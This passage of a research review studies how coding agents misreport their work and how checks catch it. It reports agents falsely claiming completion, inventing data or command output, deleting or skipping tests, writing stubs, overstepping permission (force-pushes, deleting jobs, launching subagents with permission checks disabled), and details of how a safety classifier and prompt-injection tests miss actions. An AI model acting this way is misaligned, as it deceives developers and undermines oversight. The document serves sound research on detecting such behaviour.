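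*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) proposes a stricter requirement that every claim cite its source. A program retrieves the source and checks exact values, and a model judges the rest. In the paper's example, an agent claims to have emailed a report, and the system rejects the claim because it can't retrieve the cited source.

### The nearest work on delegated results

*Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) comes close to addressing what a parent should be allowed to see. It shows a verifier a delegated task and its result but hides the subagent's work in between. It then restores the exact log of that work and asks for a new judgment. This design can measure how much the verifier's verdict depends on the log, but it doesn't compare projects in which parents check subagents with projects in which they don't.

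Some runs of *Agent Mesh* (2026), a platform for delegating work between agents, removed much of its test-driven checking. Those runs produced a live preview of the application in a browser, which no earlier run with the full checks had done. The runs were not randomly assigned, and an application can reach a preview with serious faults. Still, the result suggests that checks can stop work from being finished, so an experiment should count the good work they delay as well as the failures they catch.

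*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports faults that checks found in a large project in which Claude agents wrote programs to verify the answers of automated solvers. In every case the paper lists, the agent's own checks had passed. Independent review, comparisons between programs and planted defects revealed the faults. An agent that combined the others' work also found that one of its comparison scripts had compared no files, because the file names were wrong. These cases show that independent checks can find faults that an agent's own checks miss, but they don't show what share of faults any check catches.

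A direct experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could have parent agents delegate the same coding tasks many times, randomly assigning whether the parent accepts each subagent's report as it stands, re-runs the tests or receives an audit of the log. Hidden tests of the finished program would show which failures got through. The delegation experiment by Smyth and colleagues suggests that such a study is feasible. The study would also need to record false alarms and compute use, and to give agents without checks the same budget as those with them, since the checked agents could otherwise do better simply because they had more attempts.

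## Audits of real coding sessions

Logs of real coding sessions are a better guide than benchmarks to how often agents make false reports in ordinary use, because they record what agents told developers who needed the work done, rather than how agents behaved on tasks that researchers chose. However, most of the evidence concerns agents' reports to users, not subagents' reports to their parent agents.

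### What developers noticed

In the largest audit, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A language model read each session and listed 29,896 candidate episodes. A second pass removed those that the quoted conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

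The agent misreported the state of its own work in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640. In one case, a developer asked the agent to confirm item by item that a task was finished. The agent answered that all 10 parts were in place and the feature was complete. The developer's next message was a database error caused by a missing column that the feature needed.

The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport their work. An agent that rarely misreported its work could have the same share if it also made few other mistakes.

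The count of episodes is also too low, because it includes a false report only if the developer notices the problem and objects in the chat. The missing database indexes, for example, might cause no visible trouble until long after the session. A developer might also spot a fault and fix the file without mentioning it in the chat. The second pass also dropped about 4,900 candidates in which the agent seemed not to have carried out a request, because the edit or command could have happened outside the chat log. Some of those were probably false reports, but there is no way to tell which from the logs.

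Delegation makes the undercount worse because the developer may never see the subagent's report, so nobody objects if the parent agent accepts it. Tang and colleagues also merged subagents' output into the parent's turns, so their data can't show which agent made a false claim.

In the audited sessions, misreporting grew as a share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but episodes of all kinds became rarer per user message, so the larger share doesn't establish that agents made more false reports. The rise was not statistically significant within editor-based or command-line sessions taken separately. Part of it could come from developers moving to command-line agents, where misreporting made up 26.66% of episodes, compared with 20.36% in editors.

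Agents corrected themselves without prompting in 3% of the episodes with a visible resolution. The researchers selected episodes in which a developer had pushed back, so the figure probably understates how often agents correct themselves.

### Where the sessions come from

More than a quarter of those sessions come from SWE-chat, a public dataset that most later audits also use. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects logs from developers who install Entire, an open-source tool that records coding sessions and stores them on a separate branch of the project. The logs contain the user's prompts, the agent's replies, and its tool calls with their results. For some agents, they also contain subagent transcripts. An auditor can therefore compare a report with the work behind it, which is impossible with the chat history alone.

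By September 2026 the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent handed at least one task to a subagent.

The dataset leaves out some of the worst failures, because the log never reaches the repository if a developer throws away everything the agent produced. The developers chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of those sessions come from Entire's own code repository. The dataset includes no private company projects.

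An error rate measured on one release of SWE-chat may not hold for the next. Between the April and September releases, Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, and the share of agent-written code that ended up in commits rose from 44% to 59%.

### What the false claims had in common

Yang and colleagues drew their conceded claims from 1,221 of Tang's misreporting annotations. A concession is weak evidence on its own, since a model may simply agree with an annoyed user. The researchers therefore compared each claim with the session's records. They could classify 339 claims:

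| Category | Claims | Share | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | Calling work complete when a required part is missing (110) |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | Misstating the result of a check (21) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | Presenting a possible cause as established (25) |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | Crediting work to the wrong part of a program (13) |

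The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

Agents that overstated their success had often done real work. One agent had to replace the text boxes for entering domains with dropdown lists. It updated a form and the server code, confirmed that the project built, and reported, "All changes are in place." But separate controls for adding and editing entries on the same page still used text boxes.

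Of the 339 claims, 13 (3.8%) misstated whether or when an action happened, or what it changed. A script that only confirms that the reported edits and commands took place would therefore miss most of the problems in this collection. But the proportions may partly reflect what users notice. A developer quickly sees that a button doesn't work, but can't easily tell that an agent never opened a file, which is the failure that OverclaimBench measured.

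### Three cases and the checks that fit them

Yang and colleagues describe records detailed enough to work out how other checks would have done on their cases, though they didn't try those checks themselves. Three cases from the start of this reference need different checks.

In the pull-request case, the agent passed 225 tests and pushed its work to the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's copy. The tests would have passed again if rerun on the agent's commit. Running them on the pull request's latest commit would have exposed the fault only if a test covered the missing changes. It would have been quicker to compare the commit in the provenance tag with the one the hosting service listed for the pull request. The tool-call record showed where the push went but not necessarily where it should have gone, so it might not have been enough on its own. A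 sandbox that restricted pushes to the contributor's copy would have blocked the mistake, but someone would first have had to configure the correct destination, which the agent had got wrong.

The agent that declared production "deployed and healthy" had pushed a fix, but the healthy result belonged to an older commit. Later checks found the old process still running and the new build not yet started. Repeating the health check would have missed the error, because the old version was healthy, unless it also checked which version the server was running. An audit could have caught the error from the existing deployment result, which named the older commit. Comparing that commit with the one just pushed requires no judgment, so a script can do it.

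The plugin case is harder to catch from records of what ran. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it had tested start-up only against a mock client. A provenance tag for that test could have correctly recorded the commit, the full command and a successful exit status, and repeating the test would have produced the same result. An audit could have flagged the gap between the mock client and the real program, OpenCode, but only starting the plugin in OpenCode could have shown whether it worked.

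Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the mock test and added, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." A parent agent that received this wording could run the startup test next.

### How often reports contain unfaithful claims

Conceded claims can't show how common the problem is, because each case starts with a complaint. For a better estimate, Yang and colleagues drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. They removed reports that were out of scope or that they couldn't resolve, and compared the remaining 435 with the records, whether or not the user had objected.

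Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim: 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 33% to 42%. The sample included one report per session, so reports from long sessions with many reports were less likely to be selected, and the figure does not represent all reports.

An unfaithful claim can be minor. One agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. The files existed and the work was usable. The 37.24% figure doesn't distinguish an error this small from a false report that a security fix is live.

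*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), from the AI research organization Transluce, reports a much lower figure, with severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. A language model judged whether agents had oversold their work, meaning that a reasonable user would come away with a materially better picture than the evidence supported. It marked cases as severe if they were blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going into production. A second model argued against every severe verdict to reduce false alarms.

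The 37.24% and 1.8% figures differ mostly because the two teams counted different things. In one borderline case, an agent listed a navigation link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts this as overselling, but not as severe, because the user could easily check the link. It also excludes honest mistakes, such as misreading a test summary, from the severe cases, while Yang and colleagues count any claim that goes beyond the records, whatever the agent believed.

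One severe case resembles delegation to subagents. A planning workflow told the agent to interview the user and save the answers in a file that later agents would treat as settled. The question tool was broken, and all sixteen questions came back unanswered. The agent invented the user's choices, wrote them into the file and committed it. Any later agent that followed the file would have built something the user hadn't requested, and could have truthfully reported that it had followed instructions.

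Transluce also ran the judge on 3,627 sessions from its own staff's coding agents and found severe overselling in 0.1%, or about four sessions. The models, tasks and users all differed from those in SWE-chat, so the comparison can't explain why the rates differ, but it does show that a team can't infer its own rate from a public dataset.

### The cost of a challenged claim

After a user challenged a false claim, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.29 user turns and 12.71 minutes. Yang and colleagues traced 286 cases from the original report to the last related activity, excluding unrelated requests in between.

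| | Average | Median | Exceeded by one case in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Agent's tool calls | 35.19 | 19 | 86 |
| Recorded minutes | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

A few long cases raise the averages. The minutes include the agent's responses and tool runs but not the time the developer spent reading, thinking and testing between messages, so the developer could have lost much more time.

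False reports caused only part of this effort. In the pull-request case, the agent would have had to find the contributor's copy and push the work there even if the report had been honest. The figures combine the effort of finishing the work with the extra effort caused by discovering late that it was unfinished. They also include only failures that somebody caught, so they don't show how much damage unnoticed failures did.

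About 40% of users' messages in these exchanges expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. The comparison didn't account for broken software, which annoys people whatever the agent says about it.

### How FaithDetector works

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, an automated version of the tool-call audit described earlier. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model to label each claim in a report as faithful or unfaithful and to return the relevant passage, the evidence and the reasons for the label.

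The detector uses the taxonomy above to decide what to check. For a claim of completion, it checks which parts of the task and conditions the evidence covers. For a test result, it checks the output itself and whether the result belongs to the version in question. For an explanation, it checks whether anything in the records isolates the stated cause.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and records with a single request: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They then matched the alarms from both methods to claims that people had already labeled, with the labels hidden during the matching. The test covered 2,356 claims in 409 reports from the random sample. The published rates imply the following counts:

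| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |

FaithDetector caught more unfaithful claims and raised fewer false alarms, so its higher recall didn't come just from flagging more claims. Its macro-F1, a score that combines precision and recall for faithful and unfaithful claims, was 12.64 points higher (95% confidence interval 9.71 to 15.49), a difference too large for chance to explain easily.

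The comparison doesn't establish that the taxonomy caused the improvement, because FaithDetector also had instructions to work claim by claim and cite evidence, while the plain prompt left the procedure to the model. A prompt with those instructions but no taxonomy might have produced some of the improvement.

### When unfaithful claims are rare

About 21% of the claims in the test were unfaithful. If a team's agents make unfaithful claims less often, a larger share of the detector's alarms will be false, as in the worked example of precision near the start of this reference.

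Suppose that only 2% of claims are unfaithful, and that the detector keeps the same recall and still wrongly flags 2.24% of faithful claims. Among 10,000 claims, 200 are unfaithful and the detector catches 174 of them. It also flags about 220 of the 9,800 faithful claims:

174 ÷ (174 + 220) ≈ 44%

More than half of the alarms are now false, although the detector itself hasn't changed. The same calculation for other rates gives:

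| Unfaithful claims | Caught, per 10,000 claims | False alarms, per 10,000 claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 | 202 | 81% |
| 5% | 435 | 213 | 67% |
| 2% | 174 | 220 | 44% |

The plain prompt would do worse at the 2% rate, with a precision of about 23%.

A precision of 44% may still be good enough for choosing which claims to review. A reviewer would examine 394 claims instead of 10,000 and find 174 of the 200 unfaithful ones. A check this imprecise would be a poor basis for rejecting work automatically, especially since rejection can lead an agent to change correct code.

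False alarms also add up within a report. If a report contains six faithful claims and the detector's errors are independent, it has about a 13% chance of wrongly flagging at least one (1 − 0.9776⁶). A parent agent that rejected every flagged report would therefore reject about one in eight fully faithful reports of that length. It would do better to investigate the flagged claim and keep the rest.

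The calculation assumes fixed error rates, but they may change. An agent that has stopped making obvious false claims may still make subtle ones, which could be harder to catch.

### How far the detector's scores apply

The scores measure agreement with people's labels, and the labels could be wrong. One researcher labeled the claims and another checked those labels instead of labeling the claims independently. The same team also devised the taxonomy and built the detector. If the labelers and the detector missed the same kind of error, the test would count those missed errors as correct results. The transcripts don't preserve the original environments, so nobody could settle doubtful claims by running the software.

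The test also left out the claims that the labelers couldn't resolve. A detector in daily use has to deal with those too, and it will likely do worst on them. The scoring covered only claims on the labelers' list, so alarms about other statements in a report apparently didn't affect the detector's score, though in practice somebody would have to investigate them.

The taxonomy and the test reports both come from SWE-chat. The researchers excluded the development sessions from the test, so the detector was not scored on cases that had shaped it. The test sessions still involved the same kinds of project, developer and agent. Yang and colleagues note that nobody has tested the detector in a company's private development environment, where the tools and release procedures may differ.

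FaithDetector examines what a report states, so it may miss omissions like those in OverclaimBench.

The detector also needs complete records, including the transcripts of any subagents. If the parent's log contains only a subagent's confident summary, the detector may count that summary as evidence.

Yang and colleagues don't report separate scores for sessions with subagents, and few of their published cases mention one. They list subagents' reports to an orchestrating agent as a subject for future work. SWE-chat already provides some of the necessary data, since it includes subagents' transcripts for agents that support them. Researchers could check each subagent's final report against its transcript, then identify which false claims the orchestrating agent repeated to the user.

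## Results from checks in everyday use

Companies that run coding agents can count how often their checks are triggered, but they rarely know what the checks miss. Almost all the published figures come from firms that sell or use the tools and that chose what to measure. The most detailed figures are for auto mode, a Claude Code feature that replaces most permission prompts with a classifier model that decides whether a proposed action may go ahead.

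### How auto mode judges an action

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, many tool calls run without review by the classifier, including file searches and other read-only calls, as well as edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect later through version control. The classifier reviews riskier calls, including most shell commands, web requests and subagent launches.

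It works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, checks each call. If the filter flags a call, the model rechecks the same material and reasons about it before deciding. The agent receives the reason for each refusal and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and defers to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't sway the classifier by claiming that "the user implicitly approved this earlier", and hostile text in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool output made the classifier worse at spotting actions that went too far. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then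 blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

This design prevents the classifier from checking provenance. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to injected instructions. The design wouldn't work for an auditor of work reports, which needs to see output such as "2 passed" to judge the claim "all tests pass".

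### Checks at both ends of a delegation

Auto mode also runs the classifier when a parent agent delegates work to a subagent and when the result comes back. The first check can refuse the handoff, and it has to happen before the subagent starts because the parent's brief then takes the place of the user's message, so whatever the brief requests looks authorized. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy up old branches, and the parent tells a subagent to delete every remote branch older than a month. If the classifier checked only the subagent, the deletions would look authorized because the brief clearly asks for them.

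Claude Code checks a subagent's work on return because a subagent given a harmless task may be hijacked partway through by a page it reads. The classifier reviews the subagent's full action history, and if it flags a problem, Claude Code puts a security warning in front of the result. The parent agent still gets the result and decides what to do with it.

Anthropic's two posts on auto mode don't include an error rate for the return check or data on how often parent agents act on its warnings. Even a very accurate check would probably not flag the missing database indexes, because nothing the subagent did in that case was dangerous.

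### What the classifier misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| | Ordinary tool calls wrongly blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false alarms from about 850 per 10,000 ordinary calls to about 40, but it let through more than twice as many dangerous actions.

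An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the test omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The sample is also small: a 17% miss rate means about nine actions, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate between roughly 9% and 30%.

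In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR", and the classifier counted this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed the benefits.

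These rates don't give the classifier's precision, because nobody has published how common dangerous actions are. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 calls would include ten dangerous ones. At the rate for overeager actions, the classifier would block about eight of those and 40 harmless calls, so only one block in six would be correct. That may be acceptable here, since the agent usually needs only one retry after a false alarm.

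### The classifier against human reviewers

Auto mode replaces a person clicking "approve", so its misses should be compared with that person's. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured.

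Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. They refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands the classifier missed were apparently also the hardest for people to spot.

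The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change.

Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either side in this study. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, so someone guarding a real production database might read more carefully than they did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

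Its usage data suggest that careful review is uncommon. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Most prompts are presumably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, but the contrast suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a stream of single commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off altogether, and those users would have no check at all without the classifier.

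### Auto mode in production and under attack

Anthropic reviewed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

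This is weaker evidence than the tester study, because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the task. The sample also contains only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag auto mode sessions for milder reasons, a smaller percentage of them will be serious even if auto mode prevents nothing.

Block counts include false alarms, so they don't show how often the classifier catches real failures. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block, which Anthropic cites as a sign that the classifier is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block (1 − 0.996²⁵), so Gusto's figure could come entirely from false alarms. Someone would have to examine a sample of the blocked actions to see how many blocks were correct.

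Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, also tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks Anthropic had seen while making the changes, so it may overstate the improvement. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. One of the main changes gave the classifier more facts about the project, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains uncommitted work.

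Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, in a test that Anthropic commissioned:

| | Attacks that succeeded with the check | Attacks that succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models, auto mode | 0% | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex's Auto-review | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude models left auto mode almost nothing to catch, so the zero is better evidence about the models than about the check. The Codex row is stronger evidence that such a check can work. With Auto-review on, successful attacks fell by about two-thirds, from roughly 137 of 720 to 42. The test is a poor basis for ranking the two products, though, because Anthropic paid for it, the researchers used their own browser connection instead of either company's, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

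All these evaluations concern dangerous actions. Auto mode isn't designed to block an agent from skipping tests and saying it ran them, so an 89% block rate doesn't measure the chance of catching a false report.

### False claims in system cards

System cards, which developers publish with new models to describe their abilities and risks, contain some evidence on false reports. In a passage quoted by Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

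The statement comes from a review by another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5. Before publication, Anthropic asked it to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions, and let it use subagents. The review criticised the draft for omitting how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, although internal reports and "preliminary measurements" pointed to the relaying problem. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable, printed it, and said it planned to analyse work with subagents in future. It didn't publish the measurements, so the card supports the claim that Opus 5 sometimes has the relaying problem, but not any estimate of how often.

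The card also scores false completion claims, which it defines as calling a task complete, successful or verified when it isn't. One model runs the tested model through about 3,200 simulated sessions, and a judge model scores each session on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Anthropic warns that the averages are useful mainly for comparing models, because every session gets a score for nearly every behaviour, even those unlikely to arise in it. Opus 5 misled users about as often as earlier models or less often, and was markedly better at admitting bad or lazy work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that this newer model falsely claims completion less often than its predecessors.

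A parent agent can't tell from a lower dishonesty score how many reports to distrust, and the choice of test can matter more than the choice of model. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's summary of an earlier card, cites a dishonesty rate of 4.6% on a test of how honestly models summarize code, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Even if this second-hand figure is accurate, Fable 5 misled users in most of its incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench, as did every other model tested. The two tests measure different things, and neither gives a general rate of honesty.

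The Opus 5 card shows a similar contrast between test results and everyday use. In one test, the model had to analyse data with code that contained a planted error, and it reported the error every time. Yet people who tried the model before release complained of unsupported claims and invented data, often followed by "theatrical retractions". It is easier to be careful with a small program that has an obvious flaw than during a long working session.

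Anthropic also searched summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes. It found cases in which the model invented command output, deleted tests or submitted programs without running them. In one case, the model wrote "Check sample 1 quickly mentally: trust" in its private reasoning and then submitted the program. Anthropic doesn't report in the card how common these cases were. Training episodes differ from ordinary use, but a re-run check or a tool-call audit could catch each of these faults.

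Another case in the card resembles the classifier's mistakes about consent. In a simulated session, Opus 5 received a reminder that deleting data required fresh confirmation from the user. It treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as sufficient confirmation and deleted 120 jobs. If an agent and the classifier supervising it both tend to interpret vague permission broadly, the classifier will be least reliable in the cases where the agent most needs supervision.

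In the September card, Anthropic also reports that its monitoring found cases in which Mythos 5.1 launched subagents with permission checks disabled. It says that these and the model's other workarounds occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored completions and were aimed at finishing the user's task. The subagent cases are still a reason to have the harness, not the parent agent, set a subagent's permissions, because a parent that can disable the checks can undo everything auto mode does at the handoff.

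### Spotify's build, test and judge loop

Spotify uses coding agents to make the same kind of change across thousands of software components, usually with nobody watching. In *Background Coding Agents*, the company says it worries most about changes that pass the automatic tests but do the wrong thing, because reviewers can easily miss one among thousands.

Each agent works in a container with few permissions, where it can read and edit the relevant code and call a single "verify" tool. The harness selects the checks that tool runs to suit the project. If it finds a `pom.xml` file, for example, it runs the build and tests for Maven, a Java build system. The agent doesn't choose the test command, so it can't run 2 tests out of 225 and report a pass. The harness runs all the relevant checks again before opening a pull request, and doesn't open it if any check fails. The harness also pushes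 the code, which removes one opportunity for the agent to make wrong-branch errors.

Tests alone weren't enough, because some agents rewrote code nobody had asked them to touch or switched off unreliable tests. Spotify therefore added a model to judge the changes. It receives the original prompt and the list of changes, and like Anthropic's classifier, it doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work. Over thousands of sessions, it vetoed about a quarter of them, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Agents corrected their work in about half of the vetoed sessions.

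At those rates, the judge would stop about 250 of every 1,000 sessions, and agents would recover in about 125 of them. Spotify hadn't yet evaluated the judge, so its precision (the share of vetoes that were justified) and recall (the share of bad changes it vetoed) are unknown. The GPT reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's test showed that a high veto rate isn't a sign of accuracy, and a recovery could mean only that the agent had satisfied the judge. Spotify could learn more about the judge's accuracy by having engineers review a random sample of vetoed and approved changes without seeing the verdicts.

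Spotify says that agents without these loops often produce code that doesn't work, but it doesn't compare results with and without them. At the time of the post, the loops ran only on one type of Linux machine, so they couldn't test the company's iPhone software. Some components also had few tests for the loops to run.

### Rewriting Bun

Bun, a popular program for running and building JavaScript software, had the tests that many of Spotify's components lack. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude agents to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices, with about 64 agents running at peak times. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

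He organized most of the work as a loop. One agent wrote or repaired code, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code compiled and looked plausible, but the reviewers found that it freed memory that another component would still use and then free again.

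The loop itself needed several repairs. Within about two minutes of the first full run, agents sharing a working folder were hiding and resetting one another's changes through Git. Sumner banned the commands responsible and split the work across four worktrees. Later, agents that had to make the code compile began replacing troublesome functions with stubs, which are empty stand-ins that do nothing, and writing long comments to justify them. The stubs would have passed a check that only tested whether the program compiled. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and says the behaviour stopped within hours.

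Bun's existing tests then provided the main evidence. They are written in TypeScript, so they didn't depend on the language of the new code, and the agents hadn't written them to fit their own translation. On one Linux system, the suite had more than 60,000 tests and nearly 1.4 million assertions. Sumner merged the new version only after the whole suite had passed on six platforms. He also checked that the tests were running, and reports that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any.

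Even so, 19 known regressions (features that worked in the old version but broke in the new one) got through. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the agents had copied an assertion containing a step that updates a list of files. Rust removes that kind of assertion, and everything inside it, from release builds, so the feature worked in the developers' build but failed in the one users received. Only a test that exercised the feature in a release build could have exposed this.

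Another regression came from a placeholder that was never replaced. An agent had set a limit to 64 where the original used a much larger value, and had described the number in a comment as a "stand-in" until a later phase. The change cut the number of file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new maximum. If a parent agent had run a plain text search for words like "stand-in", it would have found the comment before the merge.

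Sumner has fixed all 19 regressions, but their number doesn't give a failure rate for the checks, because he doesn't count the faults that the reviewers and tests caught, and other regressions may still be undiscovered. After the merge, the team added a system that feeds generated inputs to Bun's parsers around the clock, which has led to about 15 further fixes. Some of those bugs may be older than the translation.

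Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June 2026, and Sumner says that barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026), a software developer, examined the installed program and found the names of 563 Rust source files inside it. This independently confirms that the new code reached users, but not that it is correct. Claude Code also probably uses only some of Bun's features.

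## What incident reports show

An incident report traces a known failure back to its cause. It can show in detail how an agent's false report got past a check, or that no check existed, but not how often either happens. Most published incidents involve one agent reporting to a user, not a subagent reporting to a parent agent.

### 547 incidents from GitHub

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) classified failures that happened during ordinary work, without an attacker. They collected 16,586 issues (public problem reports and requests) from the GitHub repositories of 13 coding tools and models. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure and kept 789, and human annotators confirmed 547 of those. The researchers also searched papers from 2020 to 2025 and kept 185 that described ways code-writing models fail.

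Three of their 33 labels concern false accounts of the work:

| Label | Meaning | Incidents | Share of all 547 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | The agent claimed an action or investigation without evidence that it had carried it out | 86 | 15.7% |
| Fabrication | The agent forged evidence, such as a terminal log | 53 | 9.7% |
| False assurance | The agent confidently presented a flawed, unsafe or unverified solution | 50 | 9.1% |

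The labels describe what the agent wrote, not what it intended. None of the 185 papers received any of the three.

Al Hasan and Biswas add the three counts and report 189 incidents. But one incident can have several labels, so the real number could be from 86 to 189, or 16% to 35% of the collection. The counts also depend on how the researchers labeled the incidents. In a separate count of what agents did in each incident, they found 60 fabrications during bug fixing alone, more than the 53 in the table.

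In one incident, a developer asked an agent to patch a live web service by adding code without changing existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway. When the developer objected, it claimed to have undone the change and said a file comparison showed no differences, but the change was still there. The system then failed to start. If the harness had compared the files itself, it would have exposed the false claim without a failed start.

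Another developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose a database meant for large companies, at $375 a month, without warning about the cost. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30. Re-running the tests wouldn't have caught the mistake, because an oversized database can still work. Catching it would have required checking the chosen service and its price with the cloud provider.

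Al Hasan and Biswas advise toolmakers to tie an agent's claims to command traces, diffs (lists of changed lines) and checks of the environment. If verification fails, the agent should stop safely instead of declaring success. In the first incident, a command trace would show whether the agent tried to undo the change, and a diff would show whether it succeeded. Catching the second incident required an environment check. The advice follows from the incidents, but the researchers didn't test whether it prevents such failures.

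A closer review of 15 incidents attributed nine to the model and six to the software around it. The sample is too small to estimate proportions, but it shows that better models alone wouldn't prevent every failure.

### A finished checklist and an empty branch

*My AI Agent Said It Was Done. It Hadn't Done Anything* is a developer's first-hand account of a failure in GZA, a tool for running coding agents. The harness partly caused the failure. The account appears to be the original source of Jarmak's story about a resumed agent, and it explains where the missing work went.

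The developer asked an agent to build a feature, and it completed most of its to-do list before it hit its turn limit. Its instructions were to commit nothing until the tests passed, and it hadn't written the tests yet, so the work existed only as uncommitted files in a worktree. At the time, GZA deleted a task's worktree when the task ended, even if the task had failed. The resumed agent therefore started with a clean copy of the project and a to-do list that marked nearly everything as done. It postponed one step, ticked off the last one and reported success after seven turns.

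The checklist served the same role as a subagent's report, and the resumed agent relied on it without looking at the code. A code review exposed the failure because the branch contained no changes to review. Re-running the existing tests might have missed it, since an unchanged branch should still pass every test it passed before. The missing check was a comparison of the branch's starting and ending commits.

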